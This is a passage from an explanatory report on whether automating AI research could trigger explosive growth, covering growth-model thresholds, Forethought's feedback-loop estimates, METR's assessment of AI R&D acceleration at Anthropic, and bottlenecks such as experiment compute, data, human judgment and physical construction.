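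In another project from November 2026, AI agents designed a general-purpose processor core that the startup behind it says is more than four times as efficient as a conventional one. People still decided what the chip should be good at by choosing 25 test programs, ten of which the agents could use to tune their designs (TechSpot, *AI agents design new CPU architecture that's over 4x more efficient*, 2026).

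These projects show that φ_H is above zero but not how large it is, and they cover only the design stage. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) note in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that hardware improvements usually have to wait years for manufacturing and construction. If a chip takes two weeks to design and then needs a new factory, the design time hardly matters.

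Companies' reluctance to share data can also limit the spillover. Huxiu notes that most real chip designs stay inside the companies that made them, and that a startup selling its own chips has more trouble getting this data because chip companies see it as a competitor.

### When output pays for research

In the third part of the loop, better AI raises economic output, and some of that output pays for more chips, which can run more AI workers and researchers.

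A similar loop operated for most of human history, with people instead of chips. More people produced more food and more ideas about how to farm, so each generation could support a larger one. Forethought's *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025) estimates that successive doublings of the world's population, starting from 200 million, took about 1,100, 660, 140, 60 and 40 years. The loop weakened when people in richer countries began having fewer children, because extra output no longer led to more researchers. AI could restore that link, since money from extra output could be spent on chips to run AI researchers.

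In the full model of Davidson and colleagues, the amount of work AI can do depends on the quality of the software, the quality of the chips and the amount of money invested in them. Growth is explosive if

f_Y + f_S/β_S + f_H/β_H + f_A/((1−α)β_A) > 1

Each f is the share of human tasks that AI has taken over. f_Y is the share in producing goods and services, f_S in software research, f_H in hardware research, and f_A in general research, which raises productivity in the rest of the economy. The three β's measure diminishing returns in the three kinds of research. α is capital's share of income, so 1 − α is labor's share.

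To see where the condition comes from, suppose the amount of AI labor rises by 1%. Research effort in software then rises by f_S percent, because f_S is the share of software research tasks that AI does. In the long run this makes software f_S/β_S percent better. Chips become f_H/β_H percent better in the same way.

Output also rises, and investment in chips rises with it. Part of this increase comes from AI workers in ordinary production, and it adds f_Y percent. The rest comes from general research, which raises productivity by f_A/β_A percent. The economy reinvests some of the extra output in machines, which produce more output again, and this multiplies the effect by 1/(1−α). (The same multiplier applies to production tasks, but it cancels out there, because labor accounts for only 1 − α of output in the first place.)

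Better software, better chips and more investment each increase the amount of AI labor. The left side of the condition adds up these increases. If the total is more than 1, the original 1% increase leads to a further increase of more than 1%, and growth accelerates.

### The thresholds

With β_S at 1, β_H at 0.2, β_A at 3.1 and labor's share of income at roughly 0.65, the condition becomes

f_Y + f_S + 5f_H + 0.5f_A > 1

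If AI takes over the same share of tasks everywhere, the weights add up to 7.5, so the threshold is 1 divided by 7.5, or about 13%.

| Where AI takes over tasks | Combined weight | Share of tasks at the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Everywhere | 7.5 | 13% |
| Software and hardware research only | 6 | 17% |
| Hardware research only | 5 | 20% |
| Software research only | 1 | 100% |
| Production of goods and services only | 1 | 100% |
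| General research only | 0.5 | out of reach |

Hardware research matters most in these results because chips have had by far the weakest diminishing returns. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues write in *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a summary column for general readers, that automating a hardware research task counts about ten times as much as automating a task in goods production. But by the formula, it counts five times as much as a task in goods production and ten times as much as one in general research.

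The history of automation doesn't count against the formula's figure of 13%, even though economies have automated much more than that over the past two centuries without explosive growth. Looms and tractors automated production tasks but not research, and automating production alone reaches the threshold only at 100%.

The first few percent of automation raise growth only slightly, but the effect becomes strong as the economy nears the threshold. Automating 8% of tasks everywhere is enough to double the economy's long-run growth rate, and automating another five percentage points brings the economy to the threshold. The effect strengthens because each round of feedback sets off another, smaller round, and the later rounds hardly shrink as the strength of the loop approaches 1.

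Davidson and colleagues note that if the feedback only just crosses the threshold, output could take many decades to run away. They also simulated an economy in which AI does all software research and 5% of the tasks everywhere else. When they set the model to match recent trends in AI progress, simulated output reached infinity within six years.

The six-year result depends on both of those numbers. When β_S is 1, full automation of software research contributes exactly 1 to the sum, which alone gives only exponential growth. The 5% automation elsewhere adds about 0.33, which makes growth faster than exponential. The simulation also leaves out the possibility that tasks only people can do will hold back everything else.

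### Forethought's three loops

A year before the network model, Davidson and two colleagues at Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, estimated the probability that progress would accelerate in each of three feedback loops once AI had taken over all the relevant work. They left aside regulation and other human obstacles. Their estimates were about 50% for the software loop, 65% for the chip technology loop (designing better chips) and 80% for the chip production loop (building more of them). With the software and chip technology loops operating together, the estimate was 75%, and with all three it was 90%.

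The measure r is the number of times a technology doubles when the total research put into it doubles. A loop accelerates if r is above 1. If researchers do not duplicate one another's work, r is 1/β, so a β of 0.2 for chips means an r of 5. When several loops run together, their r values add. Davidson and colleagues' condition has the same structure but weights each r by the share of tasks that AI has taken over.

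For software, Forethought relied on studies of how quickly programs have become more efficient. The estimates of r were 1.4 for image recognition, 1.1 for linear programming, 0.8 for computer chess and 3.5 for a type of general problem solver. Forethought considered values from 0.5 to 2 reasonable after allowing for the computing power that experiments need.

The estimate of r for chip technology started at 5. It was cut to 3 because researchers account for only about 60% of what goes into hardware research, roughly doubled because better chips also make it possible to train smarter models, and then lowered to about 4 because the easy gains are running out. A 65% chance of acceleration looks cautious for an r of 4, but it partly reflects the view of experts who think current chipmaking methods are approaching their physical limits.

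The case for the chip production loop is the simplest. If robots can do all the work of building chip factories and more robots, then doubling the number of robots doubles what they can build, which already gives an r of 1. Any improvement in the robots raises r further. This matches the network model, in which automating all of production is just enough to reach the threshold. But the 80% estimate applies only once robots can do all the work. So the loop that Forethought considers most likely to accelerate also needs the most automation first, and much of the work to be automated is physical.

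The three probabilities are correlated. If extra computing power adds little intelligence, both chip loops become weaker, and if extra intelligence does little for research, all three loops do. Forethought therefore thinks that very fast acceleration and no acceleration are both more likely than they would be if the probabilities were independent.

### How far to trust the numbers

The value of β_S is very uncertain. Chan and colleagues cite newer estimates by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, who put r between 1.2 and 1.9 in three areas of AI research, which corresponds to a β_S between about 0.5 and 0.8. If r stayed in that range after full automation and nothing else slowed progress, the pace of AI progress would rise tenfold within about a year and a half. At the low end of Forethought's range for r, however, β_S is 2, and progress from software research alone would gradually slow.

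Some of the apparent return on software research in these estimates may also have depended on growing computing power. Cunningham and colleagues discuss evidence that algorithms have improved faster for very large models than for small ones, by about 2.5-fold a year compared with 1.5-fold. If so, a lab with a fixed supply of chips would get less out of the same research.

The uncertainty about β_S has little effect on the 13% threshold, which would be 12% if β_S were 0.5 and 14% if it were 2, because the threshold depends mostly on hardware research. The six-year simulation is much more sensitive. If β_S were 1.5, the sum would fall just short of 1, and there would be no explosion.

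β_S also has a lot to do with where an explosion could happen. If it is well below 1, a lab that automated its own research could in principle accelerate without better chips or a richer economy. If it is above 1, the lab would also need progress in chips or growth in output, and most of that happens in other companies. Current estimates fall on both sides of 1, so growth theory cannot yet settle the argument between Hanson and Yudkowsky.

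The 13% threshold depends far more on β_H, which measures how steeply returns diminish in chips. If they diminished as steeply as in AI software, the threshold would rise to about 29%. The estimate of 0.2 for β_H comes from decades in which engineers kept finding ways to shrink transistors. If the experts whom Forethought cites are right about physical limits, β_H will be higher in the future.

Another weakness is that the formula holds each share of automated tasks constant. This makes it too cautious in one way, because AI in the simulation still does only 5% of the work outside software research even as its abilities approach infinity, when presumably it would be taking over more. The formula is also too generous, because people can move on to new tasks. Chip design software took over much of the drafting and checking that engineers once did by hand, and someone who applied the 20% threshold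 to an engineer's tasks in 1975 might well have predicted an explosion. Instead, the engineers moved on to tasks the software could not do, and these became most of the job. Davidson and colleagues acknowledge that the remaining human tasks can slow growth in this way, and show that AI can offset the effect if it takes over new tasks fast enough.

The simulation's singularity within six years is best understood as the point by which its equations must have stopped applying. Ord shows that because equations of this type treat feedback as continuous, any growth faster than exponential reaches infinity in a finite time. Real improvements come in steps, since somebody has to train the next model or build the next chip. If a technology A grows by A² in each step and every step takes the same time, growth is extremely fast but never becomes infinite. Few people who use such models expect anything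 to become infinite, and Ord thinks some limit would take over before then.

### Whose software and whose output

The model's sectors are technologies rather than firms, so it doesn't show how many companies would share in explosive growth. In the model, all software research adds to one common stock, S, which everyone can use. Real labs keep many of their methods secret and repeat one another's work, so the same number of researchers may achieve less than the model implies. Patent citations are a poor measure of how far advances spread between labs, because labs often keep their best training methods secret instead of patenting them.

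Cunningham and colleagues point out that output can mean either a country's GDP or the revenue of a single AI company. In a company, better models bring in revenue that pays for more chips and data. They consider it self-evident that this is already happening. This loop can speed up AI progress even if the wider economy hardly changes.

The company version of the loop doesn't need better algorithms, since a lab can improve its models by training them with more computing power, but the lab needs money to pay for that power. AI companies' revenue has been growing about threefold a year, but most of the money they spend still comes from investors, so for now the loop depends largely on what investors expect AI to earn.

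The two versions also have different limits. A single company can outbid its rivals for chips and buy more without much effect on the price. If every company tries to buy more, the price rises, and supply grows only as fast as chip makers can build factories and power companies can connect data centers. A loop through revenue can therefore help one lab pull ahead of the others, while a loop through GDP requires gains in construction, energy and manufacturing, where no AI lab controls most of the work.

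## How much AI now speeds up AI research inside labs

Estimating the strength of the software loop requires data as well as growth theory, and most of that data is inside the labs. Anthropic has disclosed more of it than its rivals. It has published figures on its engineers' output, and from August to October 2026 it let METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, study its internal data. METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, probably mostly because of AI. That is a large effect, but it doesn't show that the loop is strong enough to keep speeding up research.

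### What Anthropic reports about its own work

The amount of code per engineer at Anthropic hardly changed from 2021 to 2024. It began to climb in 2025, when Claude could run code instead of only suggesting it, and climbed faster in 2026 as the models worked on their own for longer. Anthropic reports that by the second quarter of 2026, its typical engineer was merging eight times as much code a day as in 2024. Claude now writes more than 80% of the company's merged code, according to Tom's Hardware.

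Anthropic grants that the eightfold increase in code almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, argues that if a line of code is still worth as much as it was before 2025, then by all the standard economic models, an increase of that size means coding agents alone have more than doubled a researcher's total output. Some of his colleagues disagree. The assumption that a line is worth as much as before is doubtful, since engineers have less reason to keep code short when a machine writes it.

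Anthropic's other internal measures have also risen steeply. On the hardest and least clearly specified coding tasks, Claude succeeded 76% of the time in May 2026, up 50 percentage points from six months earlier. Anthropic also gives each new model some training code and asks it to make the code faster. Claude Opus 4 roughly tripled the speed in May 2025, and Mythos Preview, then unreleased, made the code about 52 times as fast in April 2026. When Anthropic compared Claude's decisions in AI research with those of human researchers, Mythos Preview did better than the humans 64% of the time, up from 50% for the Claude models of 2025.

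A 52-fold gain on this test doesn't make training 52 times as fast. Cunningham and colleagues point out that some routines have little room for improvement, and one that already runs at half its maximum efficiency can at most double in speed. AI that is good at this kind of optimization could cause a growth spurt that ends once the parts it can't improve make up most of the cost.

In September, Anthropic reported that Claude led about 26% of the research and development tasks in an internal review, up from zero in February. "Leading" meant that people only supervised and gave high-level direction, according to *Anthropic says its chatbot Claude is taking over the work* (Waldvogel, 2026). Claude never worked fully autonomously. The figure counts tasks, so it doesn't show whether Claude led the ones that mattered most for the next model.

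OpenAI has published less, but it reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to running coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months. A lab is unlikely to devote so much computing to agents that are no use to it, but the figure measures only the computing OpenAI uses for automated research, not the research that results.

When asked, Anthropic's staff estimated that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains that, taken literally, this would mean Anthropic would be just as well off without its AI tools if every technical employee could instead do four hours of work in each hour, including meetings, reading and thinking. The post describes a gain that large as very unlikely.

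People are also poor judges of their own speed. In a May 2026 review of an Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) found that a similar staff survey provided little evidence, partly because the sample was small and earlier research had shown that such answers are badly calibrated. In METR's own survey that month, technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times.

Randomized trials avoid this problem. METR's first trial, in 2025, found that AI made experienced open-source developers slower. For a second trial, METR (2026) paid 57 developers $50 an hour and randomly chose which of their tasks they could use AI for. By then so many developers relied on coding agents that METR had trouble recruiting and keeping participants. The developers who gain most from AI are presumably the least willing to give it up for a trial, so trials have the most trouble measuring the largest effects.

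### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR tried to avoid these problems by looking at how fast the models themselves were improving. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the study began on August 12, ended on October 29 and took as much work as two and a half full-time employees could do in that time. METR's team interviewed about fifteen people at Anthropic and reviewed data on benchmarks, computing power used for training, headcount and AI use.

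Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR relies on donations and takes no payment from AI companies, though it accepts free use of their models. One member of the team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict checked that person's work.

The main measure was AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. It covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. The explainer *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* describes the statistical method, which places models and benchmarks on one scale so that a model can be scored from whichever benchmarks it has been run on. Few benchmarks link the internal scores to the public ones, so the two sets are not directly comparable. To detect acceleration, Anthropic fits two straight lines to the scores over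 time and compares their slopes.

METR found that scores since October 2025 had grown 1.9 times as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic had therefore made roughly as much progress in one year as it would have made in two at the old rate. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Based on all its evidence, METR settled on "around twice" but would not be surprised by 1.3 or 3.

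Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the estimate was about 1.7 before the latest unreleased models were added. Mowshowitz also notes that the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, well below the result.

METR guessed that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current speed-up. If that is right, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old rate. METR was confident that the speed-up did not come from faster growth in training compute, but thought that causes other than AI had probably contributed in late 2025.

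Attributing the speed-up to AI is the hardest step, because the pace of progress has nearly doubled before for other reasons. Epoch AI found that growth in the best score on its index sped up by 90% in April 2024, around when labs turned to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. A new training method can therefore have about as large an effect as the one METR found. METR's baseline period begins in March 2024, so the new doubling comes on top of a pace that was already fast by earlier standards.

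Outsiders cannot check the attribution, the question that matters most for a feedback loop, so they have to trust METR's judgment. Anthropic had the right to remove anything that was not public, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that the company redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic's reason was that the information could speed up other developers. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

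The redactions do not seem to hide a much lower figure. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares Anthropic's public statement from August with the private version that METR read. In public, the company described the speed-up from AI as "not yet by a factor of 2". In private, its central estimate was just under two. It thought the true figure was more likely below that estimate than above it, but considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR also thought it plausible that models from July had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research.

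### One lab's figure and the industry's

When METR included models from all developers, the speed-up fell from 1.9 to 1.4. METR gives two possible explanations for the difference. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, which would exaggerate the change since then. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. In that case, the rivals' scores are a poorer guide to what their models can do, and 1.4 may be the more misleading figure.

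Both numbers compare a rate of growth with an earlier rate. They don't measure how far ahead any company is, so the gap between them doesn't show that progress is concentrating in one company. A company that had fallen behind could double its pace just by catching up. Anthropic's own figure also ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the choice of analysis, a much wider range than the gap.

The data are also uneven. METR saw results for Anthropic's unreleased models, and these raised the estimate. The wider comparison probably omits other labs' best internal models, so some of the gap may only reflect which results METR could see.

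If the figure of 1.4 is right, AI progress across the industry has sped up, though by less than at Anthropic. This could be because each lab is automating its own research, because gains pass between labs, or because labs adopted similar training methods at about the same time. METR's 80% applies only to Anthropic, so we can't use it to distinguish between these explanations for the rest of the industry.

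### How much faster the researchers would have to be

Doubling progress requires much more than doubling what researchers get done. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, works through the steps in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026).

Model capability improves through better algorithms and more computing power for training, and AI has sped up only the algorithmic progress. If each used to contribute half of the progress, algorithms would have to improve three times as fast to double the total rate while computing power grows at its old rate, because their contribution would have to rise from 0.5 to 1.5 times the old total. Cotra uses a range of two to three because the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are both uncertain.

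Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. If labor and experiments matter equally, research output rises with the square root of labor, so a two- to threefold gain takes four to nine times as much labor. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so keeping up the pace takes more and more labor. Cotra's final guess is that AI now makes Anthropic's researchers about ten times as productive, as if each had ten days to work for every day that passes. She notes that Anthropic's staff informally report a roughly twelvefold gain from internal models.

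Her arithmetic is correct, but the result depends on the figures that go into it. If labor counted for two thirds of research and experiments for one third, the same two- to threefold gain would take only about three to five times as much labor. The staff's twelvefold estimate is weak support because such estimates are unreliable, and it is three times what they reported in April. Either AI became far more useful within a few months, or other causes explain more of the acceleration than METR thinks, or people's estimates have drifted upward. The public evidence doesn't settle this, though the redacted evidence may.

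### Whether the speed-up sustains itself

Even a tenfold gain for researchers would not show that the acceleration sustains itself. Testing this requires holding outside inputs constant, and Anthropic's staff and training computing power are still growing. Also, if AI tools raised research effort by a fixed amount and then stopped improving, progress would speed up for a time before diminishing returns slowed it again.

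How much the next improvement in the models adds to research determines whether acceleration sustains itself. Cunningham and colleagues calculate this by multiplying three elasticities, and the threshold is a product of more than 1.

Algorithms and research effort have both roughly tripled each year, so the return to research effort is ln 3 / ln 3 = 1, meaning that 1% more effort eventually makes algorithms 1% better. In Epoch AI's data on training runs, a 1% increase in computing power raises a model's index score by about 0.065 points, and the calculation assumes that a 1% improvement in algorithms does the same. Capability here is the exponential of the index score, so a 1% improvement in algorithms raises capability by about 6.5%, an elasticity of 6.5.

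The remaining elasticity, x, is the proportional gain in research effort from one extra index point. Nobody has measured it directly, so Cunningham and colleagues calculate how large it would need to be:

1 × 6.5 × x > 1, so x > 1/6.5 ≈ 0.15

Suppose that algorithms improve by 1% and the next model scores 0.065 points higher as a result. If each point adds about 15% to research effort, effort rises by 1%, which improves algorithms by another 1%. If each point added more than 15%, the gains would grow with each round, and if it added less, they would shrink.

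Anthropic's models gained 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.8. If research effort rose fourfold over those points, the gain per point was

ln 4 / 16 ≈ 0.09

or about 9%. At 15% a point, effort would have risen roughly tenfold. Even the 9% is probably too high, because the fourfold gain is a survey answer about people's work, and people's work is only part of research. The calculation also matches a survey about Mythos Preview with the score of a different model. But 9% is an average over the whole period, and the latest points may have added more.

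Cotra's tenfold gain does not meet the 15% condition. Both involve a factor of about ten, but her figure is for labor alone, while the condition is about research effort as a whole. If labor counts for half, as she assumes, ten times the labor raises research effort only about 3.2-fold, or about 7% a point over 16 points. The models behind her figure are newer and probably stronger than Opus 4.8, which would make the average lower still.

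The threshold itself, however, is far from certain. Cunningham and colleagues assume that algorithms improve threefold a year, but they also cite an estimate of tenfold for the whole training process. Using the tenfold estimate raises the return to research from 1 to 2.1 and lowers the threshold from 15% to about 7%. The loop would then already be about strong enough, on either the survey's fourfold gain or Cotra's figures. On the other hand, labs now use so much AI in research that effort may be growing much faster than threefold a year. If it is growing fivefold while algorithms still improve threefold, the threshold rises to about 23%. The calibration helps show which quantities matter, but a single new estimate could change its finding that the loop falls short of the threshold.

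Older data on software don't settle the question either. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2025 estimate by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson of the returns to software research. It implies that software progress would not accelerate just because researchers can build on what they already know. Acceleration would need another feedback loop, such as better AI adding to the research effort. The strength of that loop depends on x, for which there is almost no evidence.

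Cotra reasons that if AI has already shortened a year's research to about a month, the next models should arrive sooner and shorten it further. If the acceleration compounds in this way, she writes, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. She is right that the speed-up is unlikely to stop at a doubled pace, since the models that produced it keep improving. But the extrapolation assumes that each gain in capability adds enough to research to overcome diminishing returns, and Cunningham and colleagues could not show that this is true.

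METR's measurement doesn't support that assumption or count against it. Two straight lines with different slopes can show that progress has sped up, but the second line would be steeper whether progress jumped once to a new steady pace or kept accelerating. Epoch AI has compared seven possible shapes for the trend, including a line with one bend and an exponential curve. These shapes imply very different progress over the coming year, even where they fit the past about equally well.

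*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This is perhaps the best public support for Cotra's view, though Anthropic redacted the analysis behind the finding. The most likely bottleneck is a shortage of computing power for experiments.

Forecasters had not expected the pace to change this quickly. In August 2025, METR asked experts and forecasters with strong track records whether growth in effective computing power, which combines better algorithms with more chips, would triple by 2029. The experts' median probability was 20%, and the forecasters' was 8%. METR's central estimate for Anthropic is now a doubling on a related measure, with more than two years left in the forecast period. In May 2026, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark gave a 60% chance that an AI system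 able to build its own successor would exist by the end of 2028.

### Tasks that a program can score

METR's doubling refers to well-specified tasks, as do most of the other good results. A common measure is a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. Epoch AI found that growth in METR's time horizons had already sped up by 40% in October 2024. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the abilities relevant to AI research are growing fast in public models and becoming harder to measure. Cunningham and colleagues report that models generally beat people at optimization problems when the people have between 8 and 40 hours to work on them.

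A 50% success rate is more useful when a program can check the answer. If attempts succeed or fail independently, a lab that runs five has a 97% chance of at least one success, and the program can identify it. Without an automatic check, a person has to read and judge all five. For automated research, the length of a task therefore matters less than whether the lab can easily score the result.

Results on other parts of AI research are weaker. In their reports on recent models, developers give low pass rates for complex debugging problems. Cunningham and colleagues add that benchmark questions differ from the problems that come up in training a real language model, and that such results are hard to put on a common scale.

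It is also unclear whether AI is worse at choosing what to try or at carrying it out. Cunningham and colleagues cite two relevant papers. *Can LLMs generate novel research ideas?* (2025), by Si, Yang and Hashimoto, found that AI-generated research ideas earned high ratings compared with human ones, though a high rating doesn't show that an idea works. *Why LLMs aren't scientists yet* (2026), by Trehan and Chopra, drew on four attempts at autonomous research and found weaknesses in both the ideas and the execution.

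METR reports that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, though researchers described "signs of life". AI could still double the pace of research at Anthropic by carrying out people's ideas much faster, because most AI research consists of carrying out ideas.

This would also limit the speed-up. As AI does the engineering faster, more of the remaining time goes into choosing what to try and judging whether it worked. If AI doesn't improve at these too, people's judgment becomes the bottleneck, much as chip engineers ended up spending their time on what design software could not do. Anthropic's comparison of research decisions is one of the few public signs that AI is improving here. In it, Claude went from even with people to somewhat better.

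The evidence's bias toward checkable tasks matters less for the loop than it might seem, because the loop depends only on the abilities that help to build AI. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where checking a result takes few resources, such as in making a model run faster. Checking a new model architecture takes many more, because a lab may have to train a large model to find out whether it works. AI progress could therefore speed up through thousands of small, easily tested improvements, even if people still came up with the larger ideas at about the same rate as before.

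## Why faster AI research need not mean a faster economy

Even if AI doubles the pace of research at a lab, the rest of the economy may produce little more than before. Research needs inputs besides labor, such as computing power for experiments. A better model then changes little outside the lab until companies put it to use, which can depend on factories and permits. A shortage at any of these points can hold back everything else.

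Two inputs are complementary when more of one does little good without more of the other. Left and right shoes are the extreme case. A factory that makes ten times as many left shoes can't sell any more pairs until it also makes more right ones.

Similar arithmetic applies to research, though the case is less extreme. Suppose a lab's project takes ten days, five for writing code and five for running experiments. If AI makes the coding ten times faster, the project takes 5.5 days, and the lab finishes about 1.8 times as many projects. Even if the coding took no time, the lab would only double its output.

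Under Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, the largest possible speedup is one divided by the share of the work that doesn't speed up. *AI's most important number has never been measured* applies the law to office work. If people still have to do a fifth of a job, AI can make it at most five times faster, and if they have to do a tenth, at most ten times. The published estimates of this share come from studies of how people spend their time today, which don't show how little human work the job needs.

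Economists measure complementarity by the elasticity of substitution, σ, which is the percentage by which firms shift from one input towards another when their relative price changes by 1%. For left and right shoes, σ is zero. If σ is below 1, a scarce input eventually limits output, and if it is above 1, enough of the other input can make up for the shortage. In Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett cite an estimate of 0.7 for labor and capital in US manufacturing. If σ were also 0.7 for researchers and computing power, and the two counted equally, an unlimited number of AI researchers with a fixed supply of chips would raise research output only about fivefold.

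### Computing power for experiments

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimated σ for AI research from the choices of four labs (OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek) between 2014 and 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to wages over that period, and the labs used far more of it per employee. The increase was large enough to give a σ of 2.58. If that estimate is right, AI researchers could largely make up for a shortage of chips.

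But the labs' best models also grew, and researchers may need fairly large experiments to test whether an idea works in a large model. Whitfill and Wu repeated the calculation, this time counting how many experiments near the size of the latest models a lab could afford. The price of such an experiment rose faster than wages, and they estimated σ at −0.10. Their model doesn't allow a negative σ, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would make researchers and experiments perfect complements, so extra researchers could not make up for a shortage of experiments.

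Software improvement alone could become explosive under the first estimate if diminishing returns were weak enough. Under the second, it could do so only if β were negative, meaning that each advance made the next one easier. Human researchers could then have set off an explosion without AI, so Whitfill and Wu consider a negative β implausible.

The data are too weak to decide between the two. There are only 27 yearly observations, and Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research computing. They assumed that it was a third of training computing at every lab in every year, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. Epoch AI estimated that final training runs took only a tenth of OpenAI's research computing that year, which suggests a very different ratio. Using the wrong ratio would matter little if the true ratio stayed the same throughout, but if it changed, the second estimate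 could be badly wrong, because it treats the number of large experiments as roughly constant.

Cunningham and colleagues suggest that labs could settle the question by giving teams randomly chosen amounts of labor and computing power. A cheaper option is to ask research managers how much more they would achieve with twice the staff, twice the computing power, or both.

AI might also get around the shortage by learning more from small experiments. A lab that can predict the result of a large run from one a thousandth of the size can test a thousand ideas with the computing power one large run would need. But this works only if the benefits of good ideas can be measured at small scale.

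### Algorithms that pay off only at large scale

By one estimate, better algorithms made training language models about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find out where that gain came from. They removed innovations from a small modern model and measured how much more computing power it then needed to perform equally well. Most innovations reduced the computing power needed by less than a factor of two. All of them together, including the switch from an older design called the LSTM to the transformer, reduced it by a factor of 7.9. Multiplying the separate gains would have given 21.7, so some of them overlap.

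But the transformer's advantage grew with scale. When Gundlach and colleagues required better performance, its advantage over the LSTM widened from about 8-fold to 29-fold. Extending the trend to 2023 levels of computing power gave a 352-fold advantage. A better rule for dividing computing power between model size and training data added another factor of 3.7. On a logarithmic scale, these two changes make up 88% of the 3,360-fold total gain that Gundlach and colleagues could account for.

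If this is right, a lab that automates its research but can't get more chips will benefit less from new algorithms than past progress suggests. It may also miss the best ones, since they can look unremarkable in small tests. But the largest transformer in these experiments had only 29 million parameters, and the main result depends on extrapolating the trend far beyond that size. The study also ends in 2023, before reasoning models.

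Cunningham and colleagues offer another explanation for the pattern. Labs may have found algorithms that suit large models because they expected their supply of chips to keep growing. A lab with a fixed supply would have reason to look for algorithms that make better use of small training runs, as academic researchers already do. The evidence on scale therefore makes past progress a poor guide to a software loop without new chips, but it doesn't rule such a loop out.

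### Data and human judgment

Data could limit the loop too. Cunningham and colleagues think that better filtering of the text used in early training is probably a one-time gain. Later training relies more on practice tasks, which AI could help create. These are easiest to make when a program can check the answer, as in much of software development. In many other jobs, it takes months to find out whether the work was good. Technologik's *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement* argues that developers need to deploy models across society partly to get the data for improving them. A shortage of data may therefore slow AI's spread to other jobs more than it slows AI's work on AI.

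The AI researcher Nathan Lambert expects human judgment to be the main limit. His *Lossy self-improvement*, published in Interconnects, describes a researcher who benefits a lot from three or four coding agents. Some people can manage 30 or 40, but few could think of 300 useful tasks a day. The agents also tend to try the same things because they are so similar, so each additional one adds less. They do best with a single number to optimize, while the best researchers combine many ideas without making the model worse at something else. Research leaders also have to decide which projects get computing power, and Lambert doubts that a company will hand billions of dollars' worth of it to AI systems working alone.

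Cunningham and colleagues report a METR experiment that gives Lambert some support. Agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model. They found the first improvements cheaply, but their progress roughly stopped after the first few thousand dollars, while spending on human labor kept producing gains at about $2,500 for each 1% of extra speed. The agents' result comes from a single run.

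Lambert thinks progress will look more like a straight line than an exponential curve in hindsight. METR found that Anthropic's models have been improving about twice as fast, which counts against a single straight line. This finding could still fit his broader view if coding agents gave research a large boost that they can't repeat.

The writer Ramez Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, estimates that the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. He uses the model of Cunningham and colleagues, whose own rough figures put the loop at about 60% of the required strength (a 9% gain in research per index point, against a threshold of 15%). The gap between the two estimates shows how much the result depends on quantities that nobody has measured well. Naam also wrote that there were no signs of acceleration, but METR reported some about a month later.

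### Physical construction

AI can relieve a shortage of chips by helping to produce more of them. But Erdil and Barnett point out that companies would have to use AI throughout the semiconductor supply chain, and probably in the industries that supply it. Each cycle of improvement would then take as long as the construction it requires, so the cycles are unlikely to keep getting shorter as they do in Ord's most explosive scenarios.

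Local opposition can slow construction further. Cunningham and colleagues cite a report that it led to the cancellation of at least 20 data center projects in the United States in the first three months of 2026.

Much research outside AI also involves physical work. Erdil and Barnett reviewed 14 tasks from a US government-sponsored survey of what medical scientists do, and judged that abstract reasoning alone was enough for six, but for only one of the five most important. Handling toxic materials and preparing tissue samples, for example, need more than reasoning. AI research is unusual because most of it takes place on computers, so AI can speed up that research long before it can run a medical laboratory.

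Technologik describes a scenario in which someone asks an AI system to develop and mass-produce a cure for Alzheimer's disease. The system needs more computing power, so it pays a second system to build a data center. The second pays a third to mine the copper, and the third pays a fourth to build a power plant. This activity could add a great deal to economic output without anyone buying a final product. The systems would still have to get permits and build the facilities, and the cure would have to work in patients.

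### Narrow and broad acceleration

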